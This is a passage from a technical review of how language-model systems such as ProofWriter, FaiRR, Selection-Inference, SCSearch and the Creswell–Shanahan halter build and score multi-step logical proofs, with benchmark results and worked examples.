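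Sanyal and colleagues object that even the iterative version isn't faithful within a step. On each call the model receives the entire rule base and writes the conclusion before the premises it cites, so it may not have used those premises to reach the conclusion. To look for evidence of this, they took rule bases on which ProofWriter had made mistakes, deleted the irrelevant sentences, and gradually put them back. From "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", the model correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. Once they added "Steve is blue", it concluded that Dave, who was not mentioned in the input, is quiet, and cited the fact about Chris.

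The examples were picked from cases where the model had already failed, so they don't show how often such errors occur. The objection is still sound, because the answer depends on the list of conclusions, but nothing in the design guarantees that a conclusion came from the premises listed beside it.

### The limits of exhaustive derivation

Deriving every conclusion takes many model calls. Rule bases in the closed-world depth-5 set have 9.8 derivable conclusions on average and as many as 21, so a typical run takes about 11 calls, including the one that returns "None". A question that needs one step takes as many calls as a question that needs five. The number of unneeded conclusions grows with the rule base. If it described 100 people in the same way as Anne, it would yield 400 conclusions, and a proof that Anne is young would use at most three of them. The input also gets longer with each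 call, and a few of the existing puzzles already reached T5's default limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Exhaustive derivation produces a list of conclusions that doesn't depend on the question, so one run can serve every question about a rule base. The depth-5 set has about 20 questions for each rule base. Exhaustive derivation also rarely misses a conclusion. Sanyal and colleagues found that ProofWriter generated all the conclusions a proof needed at every depth they tested, while their own system, which uses the question to choose its steps, missed about 5% of them in the deepest proofs. Their system was 3.5 times faster on average.

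When ProofWriter fails, it has often stopped too soon. Of 50 errors that Sanyal and colleagues examined, some from the test with unfamiliar names, half occurred because the model output "None" while there was still something to derive. ProofWriter then labels a provable statement unknown or false and gives no proof to check. About 30% of the errors were wrong inferences, which the program adds to the rule base, so later steps use them as premises.

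The method also needs a statement to look up. ProofWriter searches its list for the statement's exact wording, then adds or removes "not" and searches again. This works for true-or-false questions in template English. The list in the Anne example contains the answer to "Who is tall?", but ProofWriter has no component to interpret the question and select Anne and Bob. PRover is also limited to true-or-false questions, because its answer classifier has only two outputs. In ordinary prose, a conclusion can be worded in many ways, so ProofWriter's exact search could miss a statement it had derived.

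## Scoring a proof when several proofs are correct

Varied wording also makes proofs hard to grade, and varied structure adds to the difficulty. The simplest automatic method compares a system's proof with a reference proof from the dataset. "Anne is young" has two correct proofs, A and B. If the dataset contains only B and the system produces A, a strict comparison marks A wrong, even though all three of its steps are valid.

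### Comparing a proof with one reference

The evaluation program for EntailmentBank compares the leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions of the two proofs. For each of these, it counts the items that the proofs share and calculates an F1 score, which is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Jaccard similarity, another measure of overlap, is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both proofs.

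```
F1      = 2 × shared / (predicted + reference)
Jaccard = shared / (predicted + reference − shared)
```

Against a single reference the two measures always rank proofs in the same order, because F1 = 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity. Exact match, which Dalvi and colleagues call AllCorrect, is 1 if F1 is 1 and 0 otherwise. A proof gets an overall exact match only if its leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions all match. Proof A scores as follows when B is the reference:

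| | In proof A | In proof B | Shared | F1 | Jaccard | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 5 | 3 | 2 (F2, R3) | 0.50 | 2/6 | 0 |
| Steps | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Intermediate conclusions | 2 | 1 | 1 ("Anne is kind") | 0.67 | 1/2 | 0 |

The shared step is the last one, which derives the goal from R3 and "Anne is kind". To recognise it, the program must first match "Anne is kind" in one proof to "Anne is kind" in the other. It does this by comparing the leaves beneath each conclusion rather than their wording. Those leaves are R1, F1, R2 and F2 in proof A, and R4 and F2 in proof B. One of the five distinct leaves is shared, so the Jaccard similarity is 1/5, and the program pairs the two conclusions because neither has a better match. "Anne is quiet" shares no leaf with anything in B, so it stays unpaired. If B had derived "Anne is kind" from a fact other than F2, the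 program would not have paired the two identical sentences, and it would have counted the last step as wrong too.

Once the program has paired two conclusions, it compares them using BLEURT, a model trained to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. A score above 0.28 counts as a match. Dalvi and colleagues chose that threshold from hand-labelled pairs and reported a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.80, meaning that BLEURT rejected about 12% of the pairs that people considered equivalent and accepted about 20% of those that people did not. BLEURT compares a conclusion only with the reference conclusion, so it does not test whether the conclusion follows from its premises.

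### Long proofs and regrouped premises

On EntailmentBank, two valid proofs often use the same premises but group them differently. If the reference combines three sentences in a single step to reach the goal, a system might combine two of them first and then add the third. That system would get a leaf F1 of 100% but a step F1 of 0%. Dalvi and colleagues show a real case in which the goal is to prove that chocolate changes shape when it melts. The model used exactly the reference premises and built a valid tree, but it got no credit for its steps.

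Longer proofs offer more ways to regroup. Three premises can form four different trees, four premises can form 26, and five can form 236. Most of these trees would make poor explanations, but often more than one is sensible. The results for EntailmentWriter on questions with distractors show how quickly the scores fall:

| Steps in reference | Questions | Leaf F1, % | Leaf exact match, % | Step F1, % | Overall exact match, % |
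|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 97.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 | 79.3 |
| 2 | 84 | 90.5 | 58.3 | 35.0 | 17.9 |
| 3 | 52 | 87.5 | 32.7 | 25.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 38 | 87.9 | 31.6 | 33.2 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 28 | 87.3 | 32.1 | 27.9 | 0 |
| 6 or more | 51 | 76.5 | 5.9 | 11.9 | 0 |

Part of this decline is real, since the model also chooses the wrong premises more often as proofs get longer. Yang and colleagues warn that the other metrics may exaggerate the difficulty of long proofs. They prefer leaf metrics for this comparison because different valid trees often have the same leaves. Even on leaf metrics, their own system did much worse when a proof needed more than one or two steps.

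Leaf metrics would not solve the problem in the Anne example, where the two proofs use different rules. They work better on EntailmentBank, partly because Dalvi and colleagues tried to leave only one usable set of premises. The two easier versions of the task supply a short list of sentences, which makes a second usable set unlikely. For the version that requires searching a whole corpus, Dalvi and colleagues deleted sentences similar to the reference premises. But leaf scores are a poor measure of reasoning. When given only the necessary premises, EntailmentWriter had a leaf F1 of 99.0% but a step F1 of 51.5%.

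Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 trees from this easiest version by hand to estimate how many valid proofs the automatic score misses. They judged 58% fully correct, whereas automatic comparison with the reference gave about 35%. With only 50 trees, the true figure could plausibly be between 44% and 72%, but even 44% is well above the automatic score.

### Listing every correct proof

If a dataset lists every correct proof, a scoring program can accept any of them. ProofWriter's reference files list all the proofs for each provable question and for every other conclusion that follows from the rule base. Tafjord and colleagues count a proof as correct if it exactly matches one on the list, ignoring intermediate conclusions. Proofs A and B would both get full marks. ProofWriter's low scores on deep proofs therefore don't come from choosing a different valid proof.

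A program can list every correct proof only because the rule bases are small and written in formal notation. Nobody can list every acceptable explanation of a science question this way. Training is a separate problem, since a model that learns to write one proof needs one target. Tafjord and colleagues pick one of the shortest proofs at random.

### Predicting the whole set

multiPRover, the extension of PRover mentioned earlier, tries to produce all the proofs of a statement. Saha and colleagues also score it on the full set. For each question, precision is the share of its proofs that exactly match a reference proof, and recall is the share of reference proofs that it found. Full accuracy requires the right answer and every proof, with no extras. A system that gives only proof A for "Anne is young" has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and a full accuracy of 0.

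Simply taking PRover's three most probable proofs fails, because 87% of the questions have only one. Two of the three are then bound to be wrong. Saha and colleagues designed two models that also learn how many proofs to give:

- The parallel version changes PRover's classifiers so that they estimate three probabilities for each sentence and each edge, one for each possible proof. It produces all the proofs at once and leaves any it doesn't need empty.
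- The iterative version predicts one proof, then uses additional network layers to update its vectors for the sentences and edges before predicting the next. It stops when it predicts an empty proof.

The order of the proofs doesn't matter, so training should not penalise a model for giving A before B. For each question, an algorithm pairs the predicted proofs with the reference proofs in whatever way makes the total error smallest, and training reduces that error. The results on RuleTaker questions up to depth 5 are:

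| % | Precision | Recall | F1 | Full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRover, one proof | 87.1 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 81.2 |
| PRover, three most probable proofs | 33.3 | 86.7 | 47.2 | 0.0 |
| multiPRover, parallel | 87.2 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 83.8 |
| multiPRover, iterative | 89.1 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 85.5 |

The iterative version has about twice as many parameters as PRover (742 million against 361 million), but its lead probably comes more from the pairing method than from the additional layers. When Saha and colleagues kept the iterative model but trained it to give the proofs in a fixed order, its F1 on the validation questions fell from 89.0% to 85.6%, about the same as PRover's 85.5%.

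At depth 5, where 23% of the questions have several proofs and producing more than one should help most, the iterative version's F1 was 70.6%. The parallel version, which produces the proofs all at once, scored 64.9%, lower than the 67.7% of a PRover model that was trained on all the proofs but gives only one.

Both versions of multiPRover give at most three proofs. That covers 98% of the questions, but one training question has 1,350 proofs, and a model limited to three could find at most 0.2% of them. Scoring on the full set of proofs also changes the task. A person who wants to check why Anne is young needs only one sound proof, but a system that always supplied one would lose marks for leaving out the others. Saha and colleagues calculate that such a system would have a recall of 92%, higher than either version achieved.

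### Grading each step

A program that checks the logic of each step can accept any proof that starts from given premises, makes only valid steps and ends at the goal, so it needs no list of correct proofs. Saparov and He built a grader for PrOntoQA that works largely in this way. It parses each sentence of a chain of thought into logic, using the same grammar that generated the questions, and tests whether the sentence follows from earlier ones.

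The grader records whether a step is valid, whether it applies one rule or skips ahead, and whether it leads towards the goal. Suppose the goal is "Fae is not herbivorous", and the premises are that Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous and carnivores are mammals. Possible steps include:

| Step | Grade |
|---|---|
| Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore | Valid, one rule, useful |
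| Fae is a cat, so Fae is not herbivorous | Valid, but skips "Fae is a carnivore" |
| Cats are carnivores, so cats are not herbivorous | Valid in a broader sense, because it combines two rules into a new one |
| Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is a mammal | Valid but misleading, because it leads away from the goal |
| Fae is a carnivore, so every carnivore is a cat | Invalid |

Saparov and He then look for a path of acceptable steps from the premises to the goal. Their strictest measure accepts only steps like the first in the table. Looser ones also accept skipped steps, combined rules, or both. A model that writes concise but sound proofs scores badly on the strictest measure.

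The grader needs a reference proof to judge whether a step is useful, though not to judge whether it is valid. It marks a step as misleading if the step starts from a statement in the reference proof and reaches a conclusion outside it. Each PrOntoQA question has only one proof, so such a step does lead away from the proof. When a question has several proofs, the same test could mark the first step of a second correct proof as misleading.

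Parsing is the weaker part of the method. The grader marks any sentence the grammar doesn't cover as incorrect, even if its logic is sound. This causes little trouble on PrOntoQA, because the prompt contains eight worked examples in the same simple English and the model copies their style. The grammar would fail on a sentence like "He often feels rather blue" from ParaRules. The grader also recognises only two forms of inference, applying a rule to an individual and combining two rules. Saparov and He found no other valid forms in the outputs they graded, but freer reasoning would contain many others.

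More recent work avoids parsing English by asking for proofs in a simple formal notation. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) introduce ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks that extends their 2025 benchmark. Models must write proofs, check them or fill in missing parts. Most tasks use a proof language small enough to describe in a short prompt. A program checks each proof and accepts any valid one.

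The checker overlooks minor slips in notation and reports the first substantive error. A simple pass-or-fail test would treat a misplaced symbol like a false inference. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that leading models often had a good strategy for a proof but made mistakes in writing it out. But someone has to decide which slips are minor, and a lenient checker may repair a real error in the model's proof.

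ProofGrid separates models that score similarly when only final answers are graded. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems graded this way, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 all scored between 87.6% and 91.5%. On one of ProofGrid's easier proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 94% and DeepSeek 3.1 49%. The two tests differ in subject as well as grading, so the difference in scores doesn't measure how often a correct answer rested on a bad proof. Success on ProofGrid also doesn't show that a model reasons soundly in ordinary English, because the benchmark requires formal notation. Some reasoners run a formal checker while they build a proof as well as afterwards.

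### Human and model judges

People can judge a proof in ordinary English without a reference or a parser, but they can read only a limited number. Kazemi and colleagues read 50 proofs to compare answers with proofs. Yang and colleagues judged 100 steps from each system they compared, and found 65% valid without their proof search and 77% with it. With 100 steps per system, that 12-point difference is near the limit of what chance could explain. Judges may also disagree about whether a step in EntailmentBank is valid, because its standard for a step is looser.

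A language model can judge every proof in a test set, but its errors accumulate over the steps of a proof, as ProofWriter's do. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that models often write proofs containing faulty inferences that the same models reject when given the inference on its own. This suggests that a model judge should be given one step at a time. Its verdict may still be unreliable, since they also found models contradicting their own explanations and reversing a verdict partway through an answer.

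## Splitting each step into choosing premises and drawing a conclusion

Language models are better at drawing a single inference than at linking several. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) tested DeepMind's Gopher models on 50 reasoning tasks. The models handled one-step entailment fairly well but did worse when a question needed more steps or included irrelevant facts. The largest model, with 280 billion parameters, averaged only 13.6% above chance on 38 multiple-choice logic tasks.

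Selection-Inference gives the model only small problems by dividing each step between two modules. The selection module chooses sentences to use as premises, and the inference module receives only those sentences and draws a conclusion from them. In ProofWriter's iterative version, one model does both jobs.

### How Selection-Inference works

Both modules are the same language model with different prompts, each containing five worked examples. The selection module receives the question and the context, which is the rule base plus any earlier conclusions. Creswell and colleagues found that the model often made up facts when it selected sentences by writing them out, which is the simplest method. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) reports the same problem in models trained to write out the premises of syllogisms.

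Selection-Inference therefore has the model score sentences instead of writing them:

```
context = the facts and rules supplied with the question

repeat for a fixed number of steps:
    selection = empty
    repeat until the selection is complete:
        for each sentence x in the context:
            score(x) = sum of log P(word) over the words of x,
                       given the examples, context, question and selection so far
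        add the sentence with the highest score to the selection
    conclusion = the sentence the model writes,
                 given the inference examples and the selection
    add the conclusion to the context
```

P(word) is the probability the model assigns to that word coming next. Only sentences already in the context get a score, so every trace is connected. On ProofWriter, "Therefore" is also a candidate, and choosing it ends the selection. Each selection can include at most two facts.

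The inference module never receives the question, so it can't tailor its conclusion to the answer. It also can't detect when the proof is finished, and Creswell and colleagues left deciding when to stop for future work. They ran each ProofWriter question for as many steps as its known depth, or one step at depth 0. Outside a benchmark, nobody would know the depth in advance.

"Anne is young" has a shortest proof of depth 2, so the system would run for two steps:

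| Step | Sentences picked | Text for the inference module | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R4, F2 | Rough people are kind. We know that Anne is rough. Therefore | C1: Anne is kind |
| 2 | R3, C1 | Kind people are young. We know that Anne is kind. Therefore | C2: Anne is young |

C2 matches the statement, so the answer is true, and the trace is proof B.

The first choice could easily go wrong. R3 might get the highest score in step 1 because it is the only rule about being young. But "Anne is kind" isn't in the context yet, so the module would have to pair R3 with a fact that doesn't fit. If it picked R1 and F1 instead, it would get "Anne is quiet", a valid conclusion that proof A uses. But the run would end after two steps, before completing the three that proof A takes.

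### Results on ten tasks

Creswell and colleagues tested the system on ten tasks, using the 7-billion-parameter Gopher model. Five tasks came from ProofWriter (depths 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, without the "unknown" questions). The other five came from bAbI, an older collection of short artificial puzzles. In three of these, the system has to work out where a person or object is after a series of movements. One tests deduction, such as working out what Emily is afraid of, given that she is a cat and cats are afraid of wolves. In the last, the system has to infer an animal's colour from other animals of the same kind.

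| Method | 7B model, average accuracy, % | 280B model, average accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, written out | 2.94 | 31.19 |
| Direct answer, chosen from a list | 57.31 | 51.45 |
| Chain of thought | 41.32 | 44.03 |
| Selection-Inference | 58.75 | not tested |

Selection-Inference beat chain of thought in a model 40 times larger. Its lead over direct answers is partly due to how those answers were scored. Written answers had to match the expected text exactly, and the small model's direct answers almost never did. When answering directly by choosing from a list, the small model came within 1.5 points of Selection-Inference, though this comparison favours direct answers because a list makes guessing easier.

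The ProofWriter scoring, however, also made the task easier for Selection-Inference. A program marked a statement true if any conclusion matched it and false otherwise, so a run that derived nothing relevant still got every false statement right. The average on the ProofWriter tasks was 57.93%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

The system also ran for only one step on seven of the ten tasks (the bAbI tasks and ProofWriter at depths 0 and 1), so only the other three required it to build on its own conclusions. On ProofWriter, it was significantly better than every baseline only at depths 0 and 1, and its lead shrank as the proofs got deeper. Creswell and colleagues attribute this partly to prompting, which did not produce a good enough selection module. The clearest success was on bAbI's deduction task, where only Selection-Inference scored 100%.

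The benefit shrank with later models. In *LogicTree*, He and Roy (2025) reran Selection-Inference on five logic datasets and measured proof accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini, Selection-Inference averaged 55.8% and chain of thought 51.2%. With two stronger models, Selection-Inference was slightly worse than chain of thought, scoring 70.4% against 72.0% with GPT-4o and 70.6% against 73.6% with Llama-3.3 70B. He and Roy were testing Selection-Inference against their own system, so they had less reason to tune it. But the pattern is plausible, since a stronger model needs less help with a short proof.

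### Training the two modules

Creswell and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the 7B model for each module, using single steps from ProofWriter's proofs. The selection model outputs labels such as "sent 4", and a program replaces each label with the sentence it refers to. This is faster than scoring every sentence and still prevents the model from adding premises that weren't given.

Accuracy on the ProofWriter tasks rose from 57.93% to 78.95%. The chain-of-thought baselines scored 15.73% with the 7B model and 21.12% with the 280B model, but they had only five examples in a prompt, while the two modules had trained on step-by-step proofs from the same dataset. A fairer test used the same 7B model fine-tuned to write all the steps at once. Its steps overlapped less with the reference proofs than the modular system's did, and it often put steps in the wrong order, repeated them or added unnecessary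 ones.

Inference was much easier to learn than selection. The inference model passed 99% accuracy after 300 training updates. The selection model trained for 40,000 updates and exceeded 80% at most depths, with lower scores on deeper problems. The grading probably exaggerates the gap, because a selection had to match the reference exactly even though a rule base may offer several useful next steps, while a given selection usually has one obvious conclusion.

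A bad selection can also lead to a bad inference. In one published trace, the fine-tuned system selected the rule "If Erin is smart and Erin is rough then Erin is white" and the facts that Erin is green and rough. It concluded that Erin is white, although nothing in the rule base established that she was smart. The conclusion happened to be true because of another rule, "Rough things are white", and the final answer was correct.

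### FaiRR's three modules

FaiRR, by Sanyal and colleagues, divides selection into two parts and learns when to stop:

| Module | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Rule selector (RoBERTa) | The statement and all facts and rules | One rule, or a signal to stop |
| Fact selector (RoBERTa) | The statement, the chosen rule and all facts | The facts to use with that rule |
| Knowledge composer (T5) | The chosen rule and facts | A new conclusion |

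The facts include earlier conclusions, so for the statement "Anne is young", the rule selector might pick R2 once "Anne is quiet" is available. The fact selector makes a yes-or-no decision about each fact, so it can pick both "Anne is quiet" and "Anne is rough", and the composer then writes "Anne is kind". When the rule selector signals a stop, a program looks up the answer, as in ProofWriter. Sanyal and colleagues trained the modules separately by splitting each ProofWriter training example into three.

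They ran the test with unfamiliar names, described earlier, on FaiRR as well. They added a test with unfamiliar attributes (for example, "soft" in place of "blue") and one that changed both names and attributes. The table gives the percentage of correct proofs over all depths up to 3:

| Words replaced | ProofWriter, iterative | FaiRR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Names | 88.4 | 95.9 |
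| Attributes | 97.4 | 95.6 |
| Both | 93.4 | 94.3 |

FaiRR has a clear advantage only when just the names change. Sanyal and colleagues argue that ProofWriter can pick up accidental patterns because it receives the whole rule base when it writes a conclusion, while FaiRR's composer receives only a few sentences. That explanation fits the result for names but not the one for attributes. It also doesn't explain why ProofWriter did better with both names and attributes replaced than with only names replaced.

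FaiRR is 3.5 times as fast as ProofWriter, partly because it uses the statement to choose its steps, so almost all the conclusions it derives are needed for the proof. The shorter input to T5 also saves time. ProofWriter took about an hour for the questions at each depth, while FaiRR's time rose from 7 minutes at depth 0 to 28 minutes at depth 4.

FaiRR learns when to stop instead of running a fixed number of steps, and it sometimes stops too early. In 80% of the 50 errors that Sanyal and colleagues examined, the rule selector had signalled a stop before the proof was complete. The problem gets worse beyond the depths covered in training. After training on proofs up to depth 3, FaiRR got 77.4% of depth-4 proofs and 68.1% of depth-5 proofs right, compared with 93.4% and 82.3% for the iterative ProofWriter with a T5 model of the same size.

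### SCSearch and the exhaustive pairing of statements

Selection-Inference and FaiRR commit to one selection at each step. *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions* presents SCSearch, which instead queues every possible pair of statements. A scoring function determines which pair to try next, and a T5 model writes a conclusion from that pair without being given the goal. SCSearch then queues the conclusion paired with each earlier statement. A separate model checks whether the conclusion entails the goal. Low-scoring pairs stay in the queue, so SCSearch can try them later.

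Pairing is exhaustive, but deduction is not, because the search stops after 20 steps. A list of 25 sentences already forms 300 pairs. The order in which SCSearch tries them therefore matters a great deal, as the results on EntailmentBank show:

| How SCSearch orders the pairs | Goals proved without distractors, % | Goals proved with distractors, % |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 33.5 | 5.3 |
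| Shared words between the two statements | 19.4 | 1.8 |
| Shared words, including with the goal | 31.7 | 26.5 |
| Trained model, without the goal | 28.2 | 7.9 |
| Trained model, with the goal | 45.0 | 47.4 |
| Trained model, with the goal, and a better inference model | 48.8 | 52.9 |

With distractors, first-in, first-out search uses all 20 steps on the original pairs and never reaches a pair that contains a new conclusion, so it can prove only goals that follow from a single pair. Giving the trained scoring model the goal raised the success rate from 7.9% to 47.4%. Training the inference model on about 120,000 additional examples raised it only from 47.4% to 52.9%.

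Better inference did improve the steps. Human judges rated 82.3% of the steps in the full SCSearch system valid, compared with 74.0% without the additional training and 65.0% for a T5 model that wrote whole proofs. If errors are equally likely at every step, about 58% of SCSearch's proofs would be error-free, compared with about 35% of the T5 model's. These figures reflect EntailmentBank's looser standard for a step.

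SCSearch has no component that can reject an unsuitable pair of premises. The T5 model combined a statement that earthquakes can change the earth's surface with another that "in a short amount of time" is similar to "rapidly", and generated the conclusion that earthquakes change the surface rapidly. As in the example about Erin, the error began with the choice of premises.

### Why selection is the bottleneck

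The inference from R4 and F2 to "Anne is kind" depends only on those two sentences, so adding a thousand sentences to the rule base would not make it any harder. But whether R4 and F2 are a good selection also depends on the rest of the rule base and on the goal. They are useful because R3 can then be applied to "Anne is kind" to derive "Anne is young". In a deeper proof, the selection module might have to look four or five rules ahead to tell whether a step is useful. Creswell and colleagues say this need for planning is why early selections in deep proofs are hard to predict.

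There are also many more ways to select premises than to draw a conclusion from them. At the start of the Anne example, a system that picks one rule and one or two facts has 30 options. Three of them lead to a valid conclusion, and only R4 with F2 begins the two-step proof. With 9 rules and 16 facts, the maximum in RuleTaker, there are 1,224 options. LogicTree, by He and Roy, reduces this number by starting from one fact. From "Anne is rough", it would look for rules that the fact satisfies at least partly and find R2 and R4. R4 has no other conditions. For R2, it would search the known facts for the missing condition, "Anne is quiet". LogicTree averaged 95.6% with GPT-4o, compared with 70.4% for Selection-Inference, but it also adds backtracking and a shared store of conclusions, so the improvement can't be attributed to selection alone.

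Selection seems to matter more as models improve. Saparov and He found that InstructGPT's failed proofs usually went wrong with a valid but useless step, while smaller models more often went wrong with an invalid or skipped step. The longer InstructGPT stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return. Prompts with worked examples of backtracking did not fix this.

Models trained to reason at length can have the same difficulty. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) tested such models on proof planning and found that accuracy dropped sharply once the problems became complex enough. It settled near one half with two possible branches and near one quarter with four, the same as random guessing.

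One remedy is to look ahead before choosing. The system in *Explicit Planning Helps Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2023) adds each candidate conclusion to a temporary copy of the context and simulates several further steps. It then adjusts the candidate's score based on the results of those steps.

When an exact program draws the conclusions, choosing premises is the main source of error, at least in *CoTu at EXACT 2026* (2026). This system answers educational questions with Z3, a symbolic solver. In the first round of a competition, it lost marks on 14 of 50 questions. Ten of these had the right answer but the wrong supporting premises, and four had a wrong answer. The sample is small, and the scoring compared premises with a reference set, so some of the ten may have used acceptable alternative premises.

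But inference can still be the weaker module when the wording is unfamiliar. Sanyal and colleagues retrained FaiRR's modules one at a time on rule bases with new names. Proof accuracy was 95.9% before retraining. It rose to 97.6% when they retrained only the composer, which draws the conclusion, and to 96.7% when they retrained only the rule selector. Retraining the fact selector made almost no difference.

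*ARBOR* (2026) finds a different pattern in free-form reasoning. It tracks errors in the long chains of thought of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and identifies unsupported deductions as the failure that leads to wrong answers. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of its infeasible derivations. Wrongly rejecting a good line of reasoning, which is closer to a selection error, took up 37.5% of the chain but was not associated with wrong answers. A model that can keep writing has time to try another route after a poor choice, whereas Selection-Inference gets exactly as many steps as the shortest proof needs and can't finish the proof if it wastes one.

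## Hiding the question from the inference module, and what that guarantees

Selection-Inference had no way to determine when to stop, so it required the number of proof steps in advance. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, added a component that stops the run and gives the answer. They also claimed that the system should have to reach its answer through its trace, because the selection model receives the whole problem but the inference model and the new component receive only part of it.

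### Four definitions

The claim rests on four definitions, which put the notions of a connected and a valid trace, introduced earlier, in formal terms:

```
Step        ⟨s, i⟩   s = the selection, a set of statements
                     i = the inference, one statement

Trace       ⟨C, T⟩   C = the context, a set of statements
                     T = a sequence of steps ⟨s0, i0⟩, ⟨s1, i1⟩, ..., ⟨sn, in⟩

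Connected   every statement in each sk is in C, or is an earlier inference ij (j < k)

Valid       connected, and each ik follows logically from sk
```

In the Anne example, C contains the three facts and five rules. Proof B is a valid trace with two steps, ⟨{R4, F2}, "Anne is kind"⟩ and ⟨{R3, "Anne is kind"}, "Anne is young"⟩. A trace that derives "Anne is kind" from R2 ("Quiet, rough people are kind"), F2 ("Anne is rough") and F3 ("Bob is quiet") is connected, since all three sentences are in C, but it is invalid because F3 is about Bob, not Anne.

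The definitions don't mention the question or the answer, so a trace that derives only "Anne is tall" is valid even if it doesn't help prove that she is young. The definition of validity also covers every step, including those that no later step uses. In one published trace on a science question, the system inferred from "doing chores is a learned characteristic" that doing chores is an inherited characteristic. No later step used this conclusion, and the system correctly answered that a horse pulling a plow is not an instinctive behaviour. The trace is still invalid, although a proof tree built from it would omit the bad step.

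### What each component can see

The system consists of copies of one 7-billion-parameter language model, Chinchilla, with each copy fine-tuned for a single job. Creswell and Shanahan trained the copies separately and never trained the whole system on its final answers. On multiple-choice science questions, the components have access to the following:

| Component | Question | Answer options | Premises and conclusions | Output |
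|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Yes | Yes | All of them | Labels of the chosen sentences |
| Inference | No | No | Only the chosen sentences | One conclusion |
| Halter, when deciding whether to stop | Yes | Yes | Only the latest conclusion | "Yes" or "No" |
| Halter, when answering | No | Yes | Only the latest conclusion | One of the options |

The labels keep the traces connected, as in the fine-tuned version of Selection-Inference. The selection model cannot add a sentence of its own unless the output is malformed.

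Hiding the question prevents the inference model from copying the goal as its conclusion. Suppose the model receives R5 ("Quiet people are tall") and "Anne is quiet". If it also received the goal, "Anne is young", it could write that as its conclusion and finish the proof. Without the goal, nothing in its input mentions being young. Hiding the rest of the rule base also helps, because the model can't use a sentence that wasn't selected.

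Neither restriction makes a conclusion follow from its premises. Creswell and Shanahan say that the system is guaranteed to produce valid traces if its inferences are correct. This follows directly from their definition of a valid trace as a connected trace with correct inferences. The design guarantees that the trace is connected, but the correctness of the inferences depends on how well the inference model works.

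On ProofWriter questions, when given the premises of a correct step, the inference module wrote the expected conclusion 100% of the time at depths 1 to 3 and 99.9% of the time at depth 5. On the science questions, 64% of its conclusions passed the BLEURT test of similarity to the reference. That figure is harder to interpret because a sound conclusion can fail the test if it is worded differently.

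Bad selections lead to bad inferences here too. Creswell and Shanahan published the ten ProofWriter traces rated highest by the system's value function, a model that scores partial traces. All ten answers are correct, but three traces contain an invalid step. In each case a rule requires one individual to meet two conditions, and the trace uses two individuals who meet one condition each. For example, under one rule, if someone likes the mouse and the rabbit, then the mouse is red. The selection model paired this rule with the facts that the squirrel likes the mouse and the mouse likes the rabbit, and the inference model concluded that the mouse is red. That conclusion is true, but only because the squirrel also likes the rabbit, which takes two more steps to prove.

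Training probably contributes to this. The inference model was trained only on steps from correct proofs, so its training data included no selection from which nothing follows, and it writes a conclusion whatever it receives. FaiRR restricts its composer's input in much the same way, but Sanyal and colleagues still attributed 20% of the FaiRR errors they examined to wrong inferences.

### The halter

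After each step, the halter checks whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. If it isn't, the system takes another step. If it is, the same model receives a new prompt with the conclusion and the answer options but not the question, and picks the option closest to the conclusion. If the system reaches its step limit without an answer, it returns "Unknown".

Creswell and Shanahan made the halter's training examples from reference proofs. The correct output is "Yes" for the last conclusion of a proof and "No" for every earlier one. The halter therefore learns to recognise the end of a reference proof, which isn't quite the same as recognising when there is enough information to answer. One test question asks what will eventually stop a rolling rubber ball, and friction is among the options. Given the conclusion that friction will occur between the ball and the surface,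 the halter output "No", which was the expected output because the reference proof had another step.

Removing the question from the answering prompt is meant to keep the model from answering out of general knowledge. But the prompt still includes the answer options, which can supply information missing from the conclusion. One question was what type of air mass forms over the ocean near the equator. The last conclusion in the trace was that an air mass formed close to the ocean would be warm, and the halter chose "moist and warm" over "dry and warm". One premise was that such air is humid, but the halter never received it. It must have chosen "moist" by association with the ocean, or by luck.

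The halter can also choose the wrong option. Given the conclusion that increasing heat energy causes an ice cube to melt, it picked "The ice cube's melting point decreases" instead of the correct answer, "The ice cubes gain energy". When Creswell and Shanahan gave it the reference proofs, so that only this stage could introduce errors, it answered 88.8% of the science questions correctly.

On ProofWriter, the halter was almost perfect when given reference proofs, but it is also less restricted there. A single prompt contains both the latest conclusion and the statement in question, and the halter outputs "True", "False" or "Unknown". Creswell and Shanahan defend this by pointing out that every statement in the dataset also appears in negated form, so a model relying on the statement alone would be right only half the time. But a model could still succeed by combining the statement with a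 hint from an unsound conclusion.

FaiRR avoids the problem because a fixed program looks up the answer, as in ProofWriter. The program has no general knowledge to use, but it can't choose between answer options.

The halter's ability to abstain is useful. On one question about the function of a tree's trunk, the system combined a premise about trunks with one about cell walls, then derived the same irrelevant conclusion about cell walls five times in a row. It returned "Unknown", whereas a model that had to answer would have guessed. When the system did answer, it was nearly always right on ProofWriter, and on the science questions it was right 87.5% of the time without distractors and 83.7% with them.

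### Removing the premises

A system that answers from its premises should fail when they are missing. Creswell and Shanahan tested this in two ways. For the science questions, they replaced the premises with those of another, randomly chosen question. For ProofWriter, they supplied only the rules needed for the proof and left out all the facts, so no valid proof was possible.

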